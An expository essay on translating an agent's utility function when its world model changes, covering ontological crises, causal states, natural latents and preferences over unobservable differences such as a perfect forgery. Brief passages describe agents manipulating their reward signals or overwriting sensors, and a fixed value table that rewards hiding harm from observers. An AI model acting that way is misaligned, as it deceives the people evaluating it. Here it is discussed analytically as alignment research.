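# Differences That Matter but Cannot Be Observed: Replicas, Horizons and Lost Pasts in the Translation of Utility Functions

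## Utility functions, world models and the translation between them

Suppose somebody takes a painting from a museum and hangs in its place a copy that matches it atom for atom. Nobody sees the swap, no record of it survives, and everything anyone observes afterwards is the same as if the painting had stayed. A curator whose goal was to keep the canvas the painter worked on has failed and will never find out.

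Real forgeries are cruder than the atom-for-atom copy, which no inspection could distinguish from the original. Around 2000, thieves took Henri Matisse's "Odalisque in Red Pants" from the Caracas Museum of Contemporary Art and left a forgery on the wall. *Quirky Matisse exhibit rekindles art mystery in Venezuela* (Ulmer, 2014) reports that nobody noticed for months or even years. A close look could have revealed the forgery, because the forger had used acrylic instead of oil and painted six green stripes where Matisse had painted seven.

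The perfect exchange is a test case for a problem in decision theory and artificial intelligence, the translation of utility functions. An agent's preferences are about the world as the agent understands it. If that understanding changes, the agent needs a way to restate its preferences in the new terms. One proposal is to restate them over the smallest set of states that still predicts everything the agent will observe. The original and the copy lead to the same observations, so this proposal merges them into a single state, and the curator's preference between them disappears.

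### Utilities, models and observations

A utility function assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The curator's function might give 10 to a world in which the original hangs in the museum and 2 to one in which the copy does. The definition does not limit the function to the agent's own pleasure or experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man who would sacrifice his life rather than let his child die, which is a preference about a future he will not see.

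A world model is the set of states and laws an agent uses to describe and predict its environment. The agent learns about the state only indirectly, through observations such as instrument readings or the light that reaches its eyes, and the model gives the probability of each observation in each state. In what follows, the observer is whoever receives these observations, with particular instruments, a particular position and a limited lifespan.

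The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who thinks rain is 60 percent likely must decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it means staying dry but encumbered, which has a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it means getting wet (0) or walking dry and free (10), so its expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities were instead 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free. The outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. A translation must therefore preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as the agent's ranking of outcomes.

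*General agents contain world models* (2025) recounts Leonard Savage's proof that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility with respect to a world model. The utility function takes the states of that model as its inputs, so it cannot be applied without them.

### What happens when the model changes

Suppose the curator's first model contains objects such as walls, frames and paintings. "The original hangs in the museum" is true or false in each of its states. The curator then adopts a model whose states list only the positions of atoms. The old utility function is undefined on these states until someone specifies which arrangements of atoms count as the painting. The original and the copy both qualify if only the arrangement matters, but the copy is excluded if the atoms' history matters too. The new model does not determine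 which of these criteria the curator meant.

The LessWrong article *ontology identification* works through a similar case with an imaginary machine built to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know atomic physics but no nuclear physics. In their model, carbon is a basic type of object, number 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others of the same type. Then the machine learns that atoms have parts. The commonsense response is to redefine carbon as "a nucleus with six protons", but nobody has a general formula that yields this step. Even with that redefinition, someone has to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count, since it has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon.

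A machine that kept its old definition would still act on its utility function. If all its hypotheses are universes of basic atoms, the best remaining explanation of its quantum experiments is that a giant computer, built out of basic atoms, simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its camera. The machine would then try to make diamonds in whatever world lies outside that computer, though that world almost certainly does not exist.

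Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this kind of situation an ontological crisis, an ontology being what this text calls a world model. He considered and rejected defining utility over observations alone, which would avoid the problem because the list of possible observations stays the same however the model changes. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, maximising a reward signal among its inputs. De Blanc objected that the builders of an agent care about its effects on the environment, and that any signal is only a proxy for those effects and one that the agent may learn to manipulate. An agent that valued only observations would have no reason to mind the exchange of the painting, or a convincing photograph of the painting placed in front of its camera.

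### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc instead tried to translate the utility function from the old model to the new one, for a simple class of models with finitely many hidden states. At each time step, the agent outputs a motor symbol (an action), the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the new state emits a sensor symbol (an observation). A table *T* for each action gives these probabilities, and a single table *A* describes what each state emits. The old and new models have the same actions and observations and differ only in their hidden states.

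The procedure looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map may be uncertain. For example, it can send a new state to old state 2 or old state 3 with probability one half each. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by those probabilities.

What makes one map better than another? De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone had labelled their states. If the models were identical in structure, φ should match them up exactly, and if they were nearly identical, almost exactly. So he added a second map ψ from old states to new ones and asked that each model be able to simulate the other. Start in a new state, translate it into the old model with φ, apply an action there, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same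 should hold in the other direction, and translated states should emit nearly the same observations. In symbols, with 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the search minimises

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where x runs over the actions and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, which is zero when they agree. (The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the last two terms, which makes the dimensions of the tables clash. The version here follows his description in words.)

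He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five cells. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several local optima, and he reported the best of ten runs. The first column of utilities below follows from his map and his agent's goal. The second applies the same map to an agent that wanted to stand in the second cell from the left.

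| Cell in the new model | Old cell it maps to | Utility, if the goal was the right end | Utility, if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end of one corridor maps to the right end of the other, as it should. The other goal translates less precisely, because the middle cell of the longer corridor has no single counterpart in the shorter one. De Blanc presented this as a first step. He described the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and left open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change.

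### Why matching predictions does not settle the translation

The corridor is an easy case because its ends look different from its middle, but the painting is harder. Let the old model have two states, O (the original hangs) and C (the copy hangs), with utilities 10 and 2. Both states produce the same observations, and neither ever turns into the other. Let the new model have two states, P and Q, that behave in the same way. One map sends P to O and Q to C, and another sends P to C and Q to O. Both maps make de Blanc's sum exactly zero, but switching between them swaps the utilities of P and Q. Only the labels could break the tie, and de Blanc's first requirement is that labels must not matter.

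An asymmetry in the hidden states would favor one map over the other. If both models include a theft that irreversibly turns O into C and P into Q, then only the first map, which sends P to O and Q to C, lets each model simulate the other. So de Blanc's procedure can sometimes distinguish the original from the copy, but it does so by comparing transitions between hidden states, which no observation in this example can check. If only the predicted observations have to match, every map from P and Q to O and C does equally well, including maps that mix O and C, and the translated utility of P can be anything from 2 to 10.

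Zubia and Jansen (2026) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification* that any hidden Markov model, which is de Blanc's kind of model without the actions, has trivial rivals with the same output probabilities. Adding dummy hidden states or renaming the existing ones is enough to produce one, so no quantity of data can single out the true model. This is a problem for a translation that relies on movements between hidden states. Suppose a learning program pads its model with a dummy switch that flips once and never flips back. The procedure might match that switch to the theft, and the curator's preference would then attach to an accident of the program. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, trace the general worry that models can agree on every testable prediction and still differ radically inside to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

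A result about neural networks illustrates how bad this can get. To find out what a network computes, researchers sometimes look for a map between its internal activity and the steps of an algorithm. They test the map by altering the activity and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be mapped to any algorithm. The paper also reports maps that passed this test 100 percent of the time for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but it requires an assumption about how networks store information that the test itself does not justify. Translating a utility function likewise needs some constraint beyond agreement between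 the two world models.

### A smallest model as the standard target

One candidate for that constraint is to remove from each model, before matching them, every distinction that does not affect the model's predictions. This uses the idea of an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation on a set relates every element to itself, relates *b* to *a* whenever it relates *a* to *b*, and relates *a* to *c* whenever it relates *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*. "Has the same birthday as" is an equivalence relation, but "looks about the same shade as" fails the third condition, because a series of imperceptible steps can lead from red to orange. An equivalence relation divides its set into equivalence classes, which are groups whose members are all related to one another and to nothing outside the group. The set of these classes is called the quotient.

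The museum has four possible states: the original on display, the copy on display, the original in storage, and the copy in storage. Each night the staff move the picture between wall and storeroom with probability 0.1, whichever picture it is. A visitor who comes every day sees either a picture or a bare wall. The chance of seeing a picture is 0.9 tomorrow and 0.82 the day after from both display states, and 0.1 and 0.18 from both storage states. Two states are equivalent if they lead to the same predictions for this visitor on all future days. The four states therefore fall into two classes, "picture on the wall" and "picture in storage". Grouping states this way gives the predictive quotient, the smallest version of the model that keeps all the predictions about what the visitor will see.

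It is appealing as a standard target because it removes the ties and does not depend on how anyone built the model. No two classes in a model have the same predictions, so a class in one model can correspond only to the class in the other with the same predictions. Dummy states disappear, and names do not matter. Shalizi and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics* proves a similar result for causal states, which are classes of past observation sequences that all give the same probabilities for future observations. Any other set of states that predicts as well and is as small is the same set under different names, leaving aside pasts of probability zero. Wentworth and Lorell prove a related uniqueness result for what they call natural latents, variables that make several observed parts of the world independent of each other and that can be worked out from any single part. In practice, a new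 model usually predicts better than the old one, so the classes will match only approximately and something like de Blanc's distance is still necessary.

In the museum example, the curator assigns 10 and 2 to two states that now share a class. A class can have only one number, so the difference in value is lost.

Must a translated utility function ignore every difference that doesn't affect what the observer will see? The copied painting is one case, and a person's perfect replica is a harder case of the same kind. Another is whether people flourish or suffer in regions so distant that no signal from them will ever arrive. The last is the difference between a past wrong that left no trace and a past in which nobody did any wrong.

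## Which differences causal states and natural latents merge

The museum example grouped states of the world, whereas the theory of causal states groups sequences of past observations. This grouping merges differences the observer witnessed as well as differences nobody noticed.

### Pasts that predict the same future

Take an observer who only watches and who receives one symbol at each time step, for example heads or tails. The symbols so far are the past, and the symbols still to come are the future. *Computational Mechanics* treats two pasts *a* and *b* as equivalent when

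P(future | past = *a*) = P(future | past = *b*)

for every possible future. The equivalence classes are the causal states. One can construct them in rounds. Group the pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then split any group whose members disagree about the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. Two pasts share a causal state if no round ever separates them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in a weaker sense than the word suggests, adopting a probabilistic version of David Hume's idea that a cause is something regularly followed by its effect. A causal state describes what tends to come next, but not how the present came about.

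Two histories of the world that produced the same observations count as a single past. For a visitor who never saw the thief, the past is therefore the same whether or not the painting was exchanged, even before the equivalence relation is applied. The relation then also merges some pasts that differ in what the visitor did see.

To compare causal states with other summaries of the past, one needs a measure of how much a summary contains. The entropy of a variable X,

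H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

is roughly the average number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions it takes to find out its value. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has 0. H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

Causal states are sufficient for prediction. For every *L*, someone who knows only the current causal state is exactly as uncertain about the next *L* symbols as someone who knows the entire past, and no other summary of the past reduces that uncertainty further. Past and future are therefore independent given the causal state.

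Causal states are also minimal, meaning that no other summary that predicts equally well has lower entropy. If a state of another optimal summary mixed pasts from two causal states, its forecast would be a blend of two different distributions. A blend has more entropy than its parts have on average, so that summary would predict worse than the causal states and would not be optimal. Each state of an optimal summary must therefore lie inside a single causal state (leaving aside pasts of probability zero). The summary's state then determines the causal state, so the summary's entropy is at least as high as that of the causal states.

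Work in the field still starts from this theorem. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2025) build on it in *Taxonomy of Prediction* and add that reconstructing the past from the future generally requires a different model from predicting the future.

The theorem has two limits that matter for utility translation. It concerns futures of every length, so an observer who needs to predict only the next few symbols may need fewer states. It also compares only summaries of past observations, and the mechanism that produces the observations can be smaller than any of these. Mahoney, Ellison and colleagues (2011), in *How Hidden are Hidden Processes?*, note that many processes have hidden-state models much smaller than their set of causal states. A smaller model does not help an observer who cannot see the hidden state, because that observer has to track the probability of each hidden state, and these mixtures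 of hidden states are the causal states.

### Merging what the observer has seen

Suppose an observer has watched *n* flips of a fair coin. There are 2ⁿ equally likely sequences, so the past carries *n* bits of information. But they all give the same forecast, a probability of 1/2 for heads on each future flip. All the pasts therefore belong to one causal state, with an entropy of zero, and the optimal predictor retains none of the *n* bits.

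Imagine that somebody won or lost a house on the third flip. A utility function over histories can give 10 to those with heads on that flip and 2 to those with tails. Over causal states, it cannot. (If the house is something the observer will later see, the pasts do differ in what they predict. The example needs a house that has no effect on anything the observer sees.)

In this framework, the observer's memory of the third flip distinguishes two pasts only if it affects later observations. Suppose that each day the observer flips the coin, writes the result on a card and reads the card the next morning. Each day's observation then consists of a new flip and the previous result. There are two causal states, one for each result of the latest flip, because that result will appear on the next card. Results from earlier days still make no difference. If a plaque displays the third flip forever,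 pasts that differ in that flip never merge. The observer's own recollections have the same effect for as long as they last, if they are counted among the observations.

The same holds for a museum visitor who walks in while the thief is exchanging the painting for a perfect copy. Her past differs from that of a visitor who saw an ordinary gallery, and while she remembers the theft, the two pasts may give different probabilities for what she will see. Once she has forgotten it and no other record remains, they give the same probabilities for everything she will see, so they belong to the same causal state. Witnessing the exchange is therefore not enough to preserve the curator's preference for the original.

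### Differences that matter to the forecast but never come out

The merging keeps a difference if it changes the probabilities of future observations, even when the observations that actually follow do not show which case was true. Some differences that the observer will never be able to settle therefore survive.

Three quantities make this precise. The statistical complexity C is the entropy of the causal state, H(S), which is the amount of information an optimal predictor has to keep. The excess entropy E is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future. Since the causal state contains everything in the past that bears on the future, E is also the mutual information between the state and the future:

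E = I(S; future) = H(S) − H(S | future) = C − H(S | future).

So E can never exceed C. The gap between them is the crypticity, for which Mahoney and colleagues write

χ = C − E = H(S | future).

Crypticity is how uncertain someone would still be about the present causal state after seeing the entire future. Mahoney and colleagues relate it to the overlap between the futures that different states allow, and describe it as information that is necessary for prediction now but that the process must later erase.

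Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney (2009), in *Time's Barbed Arrow*, work through a machine that prints digits in short blocks. It begins each block with a random digit. If the digit is 1, the machine prints another 1 and the block ends. If the digit is 0, the machine prints one more random digit and then a 1, and the block ends. When both random digits are fair, the process has three causal states:

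- In state A, which has a probability of 0.4, the machine is about to begin a block.
- In state B, with a probability of 0.2, it is about to print the extra random digit.
- In state C, with a probability of 0.4, it is about to print the closing 1.

A and B give different forecasts. If the next digit is 0, the digit after it is random from A but always 1 from B. But from either state there is an even chance that the machine prints two 1s and then begins a new block, and nothing it prints afterwards depends on whether it had been in A or B. This happens in 30 percent of all cases, and within them A is twice as likely as B, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the state. In the other 70 percent, the full future identifies the state. The crypticity is therefore 0.3 × 0.918, or about 0.275 bits.

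| Process | Statistical complexity C | Excess entropy E | Crypticity χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeating cycle of seven days | 2.807 | 2.807 | 0 |
| Block-printing machine | 1.522 | 1.246 | 0.276 |

The gap can be far larger. Crutchfield and colleagues point out that a process can have a great deal of internal structure while its past and future share almost no information. (They use "crypticity" for a sum that also covers states built to reconstruct the past. The figures here are for prediction alone.)

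The museum offers a version with something at stake. A visitor has seen either the exchange or an ordinary gallery, with equal probability. The copy is now slightly imperfect. A conservator will test a chip of paint once, after which the museum seals the painting away. The original always passes the test and the copy passes half the time. The test gives the two pasts different futures, so they stay in separate classes, and the curator's utilities of 10 and 2 survive even if the visitor forgets everything before the test. Yet the painting passes in three cases out of four, and after a pass the original is only twice as likely as the copy. On average, 0.75 × 0.918, or 0.69 bits, of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remains for good. (The theorems in *Computational Mechanics* assume that the probabilities stay the same over time, which a one-off test violates. The equivalence relation and this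 calculation do not need that assumption.)

If later observations are certain to settle which of two pasts occurred, the two pasts belong to different causal states. No future can follow both, so they must give different probabilities for what comes next.

The exact definition is also sensitive to tiny differences in probability. If the copy passes the test 999,999 times in a million, the two pasts are still in different classes, and the utility function can still assign them 10 and 2. If the copy passes every time and nothing else distinguishes the two pasts, they merge and the difference of 8 disappears. Whether a preference survives can therefore depend on a one-in-a-million chance of a telling observation, even though the size of the preference is unrelated to that chance.

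### Natural latents and the guarantee of translation

Causal states describe how one observer can compress a past, but utility translation involves two models, whose hidden variables may differ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when an agent, Alice, can be sure that a hidden variable in her model is also in the model of another agent, Bob, without knowing what Bob's model looks like. Here, Alice is the curator with the old model and Bob is the curator with the new one.

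The set-up has two observables, X₁ and X₂, such as the museum's ledger and the label on the back of the frame. Each agent's model uses a latent variable Λ, an unobserved quantity, to explain what the two observables have in common.

The first is mediation. Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, the bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one batch from seeing the other.

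The other property is redundancy. Λ is redundant if each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), or equivalently H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

The colour of a bicycle is redundant over two patches of a photograph if it is visible in both. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant over the parts of a system and also leaves those parts independent once its value is known. The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. Any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated portions are nearly independent.

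The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂. Under these conditions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

A natural latent is enough because, once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But both functions compute Alice's latent, so their values always agree. They also agree in Bob's model, because the two models agree on the observables. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so fixing the value of Bob's latent also fixes the value of Alice's.

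For the proof in the other direction, suppose Bob's latent is X₁, the complete contents of the ledger. Given X₁, nothing about the ledger remains uncertain, so the ledger is independent of the label and the mediation condition holds. Alice's guarantee has to cover even this unhelpful choice, so her latent must be a function of X₁. Bob could also have used the label, X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ too. Together these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

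Any fact that can be read from each of the two observables is certain to have a counterpart in Bob's model. The argument for sufficiency uses the redundancy of Alice's latent but never assumes that the latent mediates. Mediation ensures that the latent includes everything the two observables have in common. Without this requirement, Alice could obtain the guarantee by choosing a constant, which is a function of anything but contains no information.

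### The ledger and the label

Let F be the origin of a painting, either "original" or "copy", with equal probability. Suppose one clerk correctly records the origin in a ledger and another does so on the label. Each record also has its own peculiarities, such as the handwriting, which are independent of the other record. Anyone can read F from either record alone, so F is redundant. The two records are independent given F, so F also mediates between them and is therefore a natural latent. Whether Bob organises his model around the contents of the ledger, the contents of the label or an instruction that the director sent to both clerks, his latent determines the painting's origin.

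Now suppose only the ledger states the origin. F still mediates, because the two records are independent. But the label doesn't help determine F, so H(F | X₂) is a full bit and redundancy fails. If Bob uses the label as his latent, his model satisfies all the conditions of the theorem but contains no information about the painting's origin. If neither record states the origin, Bob cannot recover it from either.

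Real records contain errors, and the theorem still holds approximately when the errors are small. If mediation fails by ε₁ bits and redundancy by ε₂ bits, Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and asks whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. The second batch almost always gives the same answer, and leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Mediation is exact, so a model that contains the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

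Other facts affect both records, but neither record determines them exactly. The LessWrong post *$500 Bounty Problem* describes a coin with a label that gives its exact bias. Either of two batches of 200 flips gives an equally good estimate of the bias, but neither reveals the full label. The flips do show with fair confidence whether the bias is above or below one half, which is the first binary digit of the label. Similarly, two laboratories might each date a painting's canvas to within ten years. The century would then nearly always be redundant, but the exact year would not.

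Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, proves that such a coarser fact always exists, and a computer has checked every step of the proof. The theorem starts from a latent that one can estimate about as well from either observable as from both together. Its total error is the sum, in bits, of the amounts by which it misses this condition and mediation. Some function of the observables is then nearly a natural latent in the strict sense, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Contributors soon reduced the factor to 96, which is still too large to be of much practical use. A constant is always a trivial choice, and its total error equals the mutual information between the two observables. If the ledger and the label share one bit, the theorem improves on the constant only when the original error is below about 0.01 bits. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which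 would raise this threshold to about half a bit.

The requirement that Alice and Bob agree on the observables is a more serious restriction for utility translation. Their probabilities for X₁ and X₂ must match, though they may disagree about anything else. The error bounds allow for failures of mediation and redundancy but assume that these probabilities match exactly. A new model breaks this match wherever it predicts better than the old one. The theorem therefore applies most directly to the parts of the world that the old model already predicted correctly. A museum's paperwork may well be one of those parts when the curator learns about atoms.

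### How the two constructions compare

A causal state can be a natural latent when X₁ is the whole past and X₂ is the whole future. It is a function of the past by definition, and past and future are independent given the state. The only other requirement is that the state can be worked out from the future alone. The crypticity, H(S | future), is the uncertainty about the state that remains once the future is known, so the causal state is a natural latent exactly when the crypticity is zero. The day in a seven-day cycle meets this condition. The block-printing machine has a crypticity of 0.276 bits, so its state is not a natural latent.

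The two constructions can give different answers for facts about a painting. The table below concerns a visitor who will read the ledger but never the label, and has no other way to learn the painting's origin.

| Where the origin appears | Uncertainty given the ledger | Uncertainty given the label | Does the visitor's predictive quotient keep it? | Is it a natural latent over ledger and label? |
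|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger and label | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes | Yes |
| Ledger only | 0 bits | 1 bit | Yes | No |
| Label only | 1 bit | 0 bits | No | No |
| Neither | 1 bit | 1 bit | No | No |

For a visitor who will read at least one of the two records, redundancy is a stricter requirement than survival in the predictive quotient. The quotient keeps any fact that can be read from both records, because the visitor will find it in whichever one they open. It may also keep a fact that appears in only one record, but that fact may have no guaranteed translation. Because the quotient depends on what the particular visitor will see, it can lose even a natural latent if the visitor reads neither record.

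Failing the two tests also has different consequences. When the predictive quotient merges two cases, it always erases the difference in utility between them. When redundancy fails, Alice only loses the assurance that her preference will carry over before she knows what Bob's model will be. If the origin appears only in the ledger, and Bob happens to build his model around the ledger, then his model includes the origin and her preference can carry over intact.

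Even a successful translation may preserve less than the curator wanted. Suppose both clerks correctly wrote "original", and there is a one-in-ten chance that a thief has since replaced the painting with a perfect copy. The recorded origin is a natural latent over the two records, but the origin of the canvas now on the wall is not, because reading one or both records leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. The theorem guarantees the translation of a preference about the recorded origin, and that preference stays satisfied even if the painting has been stolen.

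## When a utility function survives the merging

Merging states in the museum example erased one of the curator's preferences, but some preferences survive the merging. Suppose a city official cares only whether the public has a picture to look at. She assigns 10 to both states with a picture on the wall and 2 to both states with the picture in storage. The visitor's predictive quotient has exactly those two classes, so the official's utilities carry over to it unchanged.

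### The constancy criterion

We can rewrite a utility function U on the quotient without loss exactly when U gives the same value to any two states in the same class.

Rewriting U without loss means finding a function V on the classes such that V(class of *s*) = U(*s*) for every state *s*. This is possible exactly when U is constant on every class. If such a V exists and *s* and *t* are in the same class, then U(*s*) = V(class of *s*) = V(class of *t*) = U(*t*). Conversely, if U is constant on every class, we can define V of a class as the utility of any member. The choice of member doesn't matter, so V is well defined and agrees with U everywhere. V also ranks acts as U does, because the expected utility of an act then depends only on how probable it makes each class.

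A single pair of states with the same predictions and different utilities is enough to break the condition. One number *v* then has to stand for several. If *m* is the average of U within the class, the expected squared error of *v* is

E[(U − *v*)² | class] = Var(U | class) + (*m* − *v*)².

(This follows from squaring U − *v* = (U − *m*) + (*m* − *v*), since the cross term averages to zero.) Only the last term depends on *v*, and it is zero when *v* = *m*. The best substitute in squared error is therefore the class average, E[U | class], and the remaining loss is the variance within each class, averaged over the classes. If the original and the copy are equally likely, the curator's 10 and 2 both become 6, with a loss of 16.

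The average depends on how probable each member of the class is, and no later observation can correct those probabilities. Squared error is also an imperfect measure of how the substitution changes an agent's choices. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, use the same measure but warn that small errors in reward can cause large errors in behaviour, and large errors in reward can cause small ones.

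### A guard for a painting nobody can see

Suppose the painting hangs in a closed room, and the curator will only ever see a lamp above the door, which is always lit. Tonight, with probability 0.1, a thief will swap the painting for a perfect copy. The curator assigns utility 10 to the original and 0 to the copy. Both outcomes look the same to the curator and therefore fall into one class. Its average utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and its variance is 0.9 × (10 − 9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 9)² = 9.

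A guard would cut the chance of an exchange from 0.1 to 0.01, at a cost of 0.5 on the same scale.

| | Chance that the original stays | True expected utility | Utility from a fixed table of class averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Guard | 0.99 | 9.9 − 0.5 = 9.4 | 9 − 0.5 = 8.5 |

Hiring the guard is worth 0.4. An agent that looks up the value of "lamp lit" in a fixed table finds 9 in both rows, so it counts only the cost and doesn't hire the guard.

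The mistake is to use the same 9 in both rows, since 9 is the right average only for an unguarded room. The agent should choose the action that maximises

E[U | history, action],

where the history is everything it has observed and done so far. This calculation doesn't require the agent ever to see the painting. It requires a model in which the painting's identity is a hidden state, with a probability of exchange for each action.

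Recomputing the class average for each plan also repairs the table. The probabilities of the classes under a plan, multiplied by the class averages under that plan, add up to the plan's exact expected utility:

Σ P(class | plan) × E[U | class, plan] = E[U | plan].

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a person who evaluates an AI system from partial observations. If the evaluator knows the system's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and reasons perfectly, their estimates are right on average, even with no observations. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic.

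### Same forecast, different choice

Recomputed averages are enough to compare complete plans in advance, but an agent that decides as it goes along may need facts about its past that the causal state leaves out.

Suppose the lamp is white but flashes red once if the thief makes the exchange, then stays white forever. The next day, the curator can pay 2 to have the original found and put back. By then the forecast is a white lamp forever, whether or not there was a flash, so both histories belong to the same causal state. Here only the lamp counts as an observation, and the curator's memory is part of the agent. A curator who remembers the night pays only after a flash, and can expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. A curator who has kept only the causal state puts the chance of a theft at 0.1 in both cases. Paying then seems to have an expected net gain of 0.1 × 10 − 2 = −1, so this curator never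 pays and can expect 9.

Baisero and Amato found this failure in a standard test problem. They study predictive state representations, models whose state is a list of probabilities for future observations given the agent's possible actions. In the problem, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It earns 1 for picking up a load at one end if it has none, and 1 for delivering it at the other. It observes whether it is at the loading end, the unloading end or in between, but not whether it has a load. Since the load never affects what the agent observes, the ten hidden states form five pairs whose members have identical predictions.

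The best approximation on the merged states gives a reward of 0.5 at each end, whether or not the agent has a load. The best policy under the true rewards is to go back and forth, but under the averaged rewards it is to walk to one end and stay there. Measured by the true rewards, the back-and-forth policy scored 4.5 on average, random movement 1.2 and the policy based on the averages 0.6. The agent could have worked out from its own history whether it had a load, because it only had to remember which end it visited last.

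Baisero and Amato checked 63 test problems, most of them from a public collection, and found eight in which the predictive state could not reproduce the rewards exactly. They were able to solve six of the eight, and in five of those the policy built on approximate rewards did worse than the true optimum.

Their exact condition requires more than constant utility within each class of hidden states, because an agent is usually unsure which hidden state it is in. For example, a museum might test a canvas once and then lock it away. The canvas may always pass, pass half the time or always fail. These chances differ, so no two of the canvases share a class. But someone who is certain of the middle canvas and someone evenly divided between the other two have the same forecast, a pass with probability one half. If the three canvases are worth 10, 5 and 0, both people expect 5. If they are worth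 10, 10 and 0, the first person expects 10 and the second expects 5, and no function of their shared forecast can give both values. For rewards that are linear in the predictive state, Baisero and Amato prove that the representation is exact if and only if the rewards of the hidden states are weighted sums of the probabilities those states give to future observations. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 meet this condition because they are ten times the chance of passing the test.

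For histories, then, the quantity that has to be constant within a causal state is E[U | history, action], for every action. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, state the requirement in a general form. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of an agent that acts on a world whose state it cannot fully observe.) An agent can replace its history with a compressed state and lose nothing if two conditions hold:

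- The compressed state determines the expected reward of each action.
- The compressed state, together with the action, determines the probabilities of the next compressed state.

A summary that the agent updates from each new observation meets the condition about its own next value if it predicts those observations. Predicting them does not guarantee that it meets the condition about rewards. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) also lists "predictive sufficiency" and "loss sufficiency" as separate requirements. Sinha and Mahajan's belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the history, satisfies both of their conditions.

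Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already built an agent around such hidden states. Its utility for a history *h* is

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*) U(*h*, *z*),

where *z* runs over the hidden histories that could lie behind *h*. In his example, the agent earns 1 whenever its guess matches a variable that its sensors do not currently show. It can also overwrite its sensor readings with anything it likes. An agent that valued good readings would do so, but this one leaves its sensors alone, because false readings would make its guesses worse. Hibbard notes a limit to this protection. In a deterministic world, an agent that had learned an accurate model would no longer need its sensors and would have no reason to keep them working.

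Hibbard's hidden variable reaches the sensors one step later, so the predictive quotient would keep it. The formula also applies to the painting behind the lamp, which never reaches the curator, but the curator's probabilities then depend only on the model and on what happened before the door closed.

### The sealed box

A fixed table of averages can also reward an agent for hiding harm. In the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), a reader imagined putting a person into a black box that tortures them for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. The reader gave the box a distinctly negative value even though nobody could ever observe the victim.

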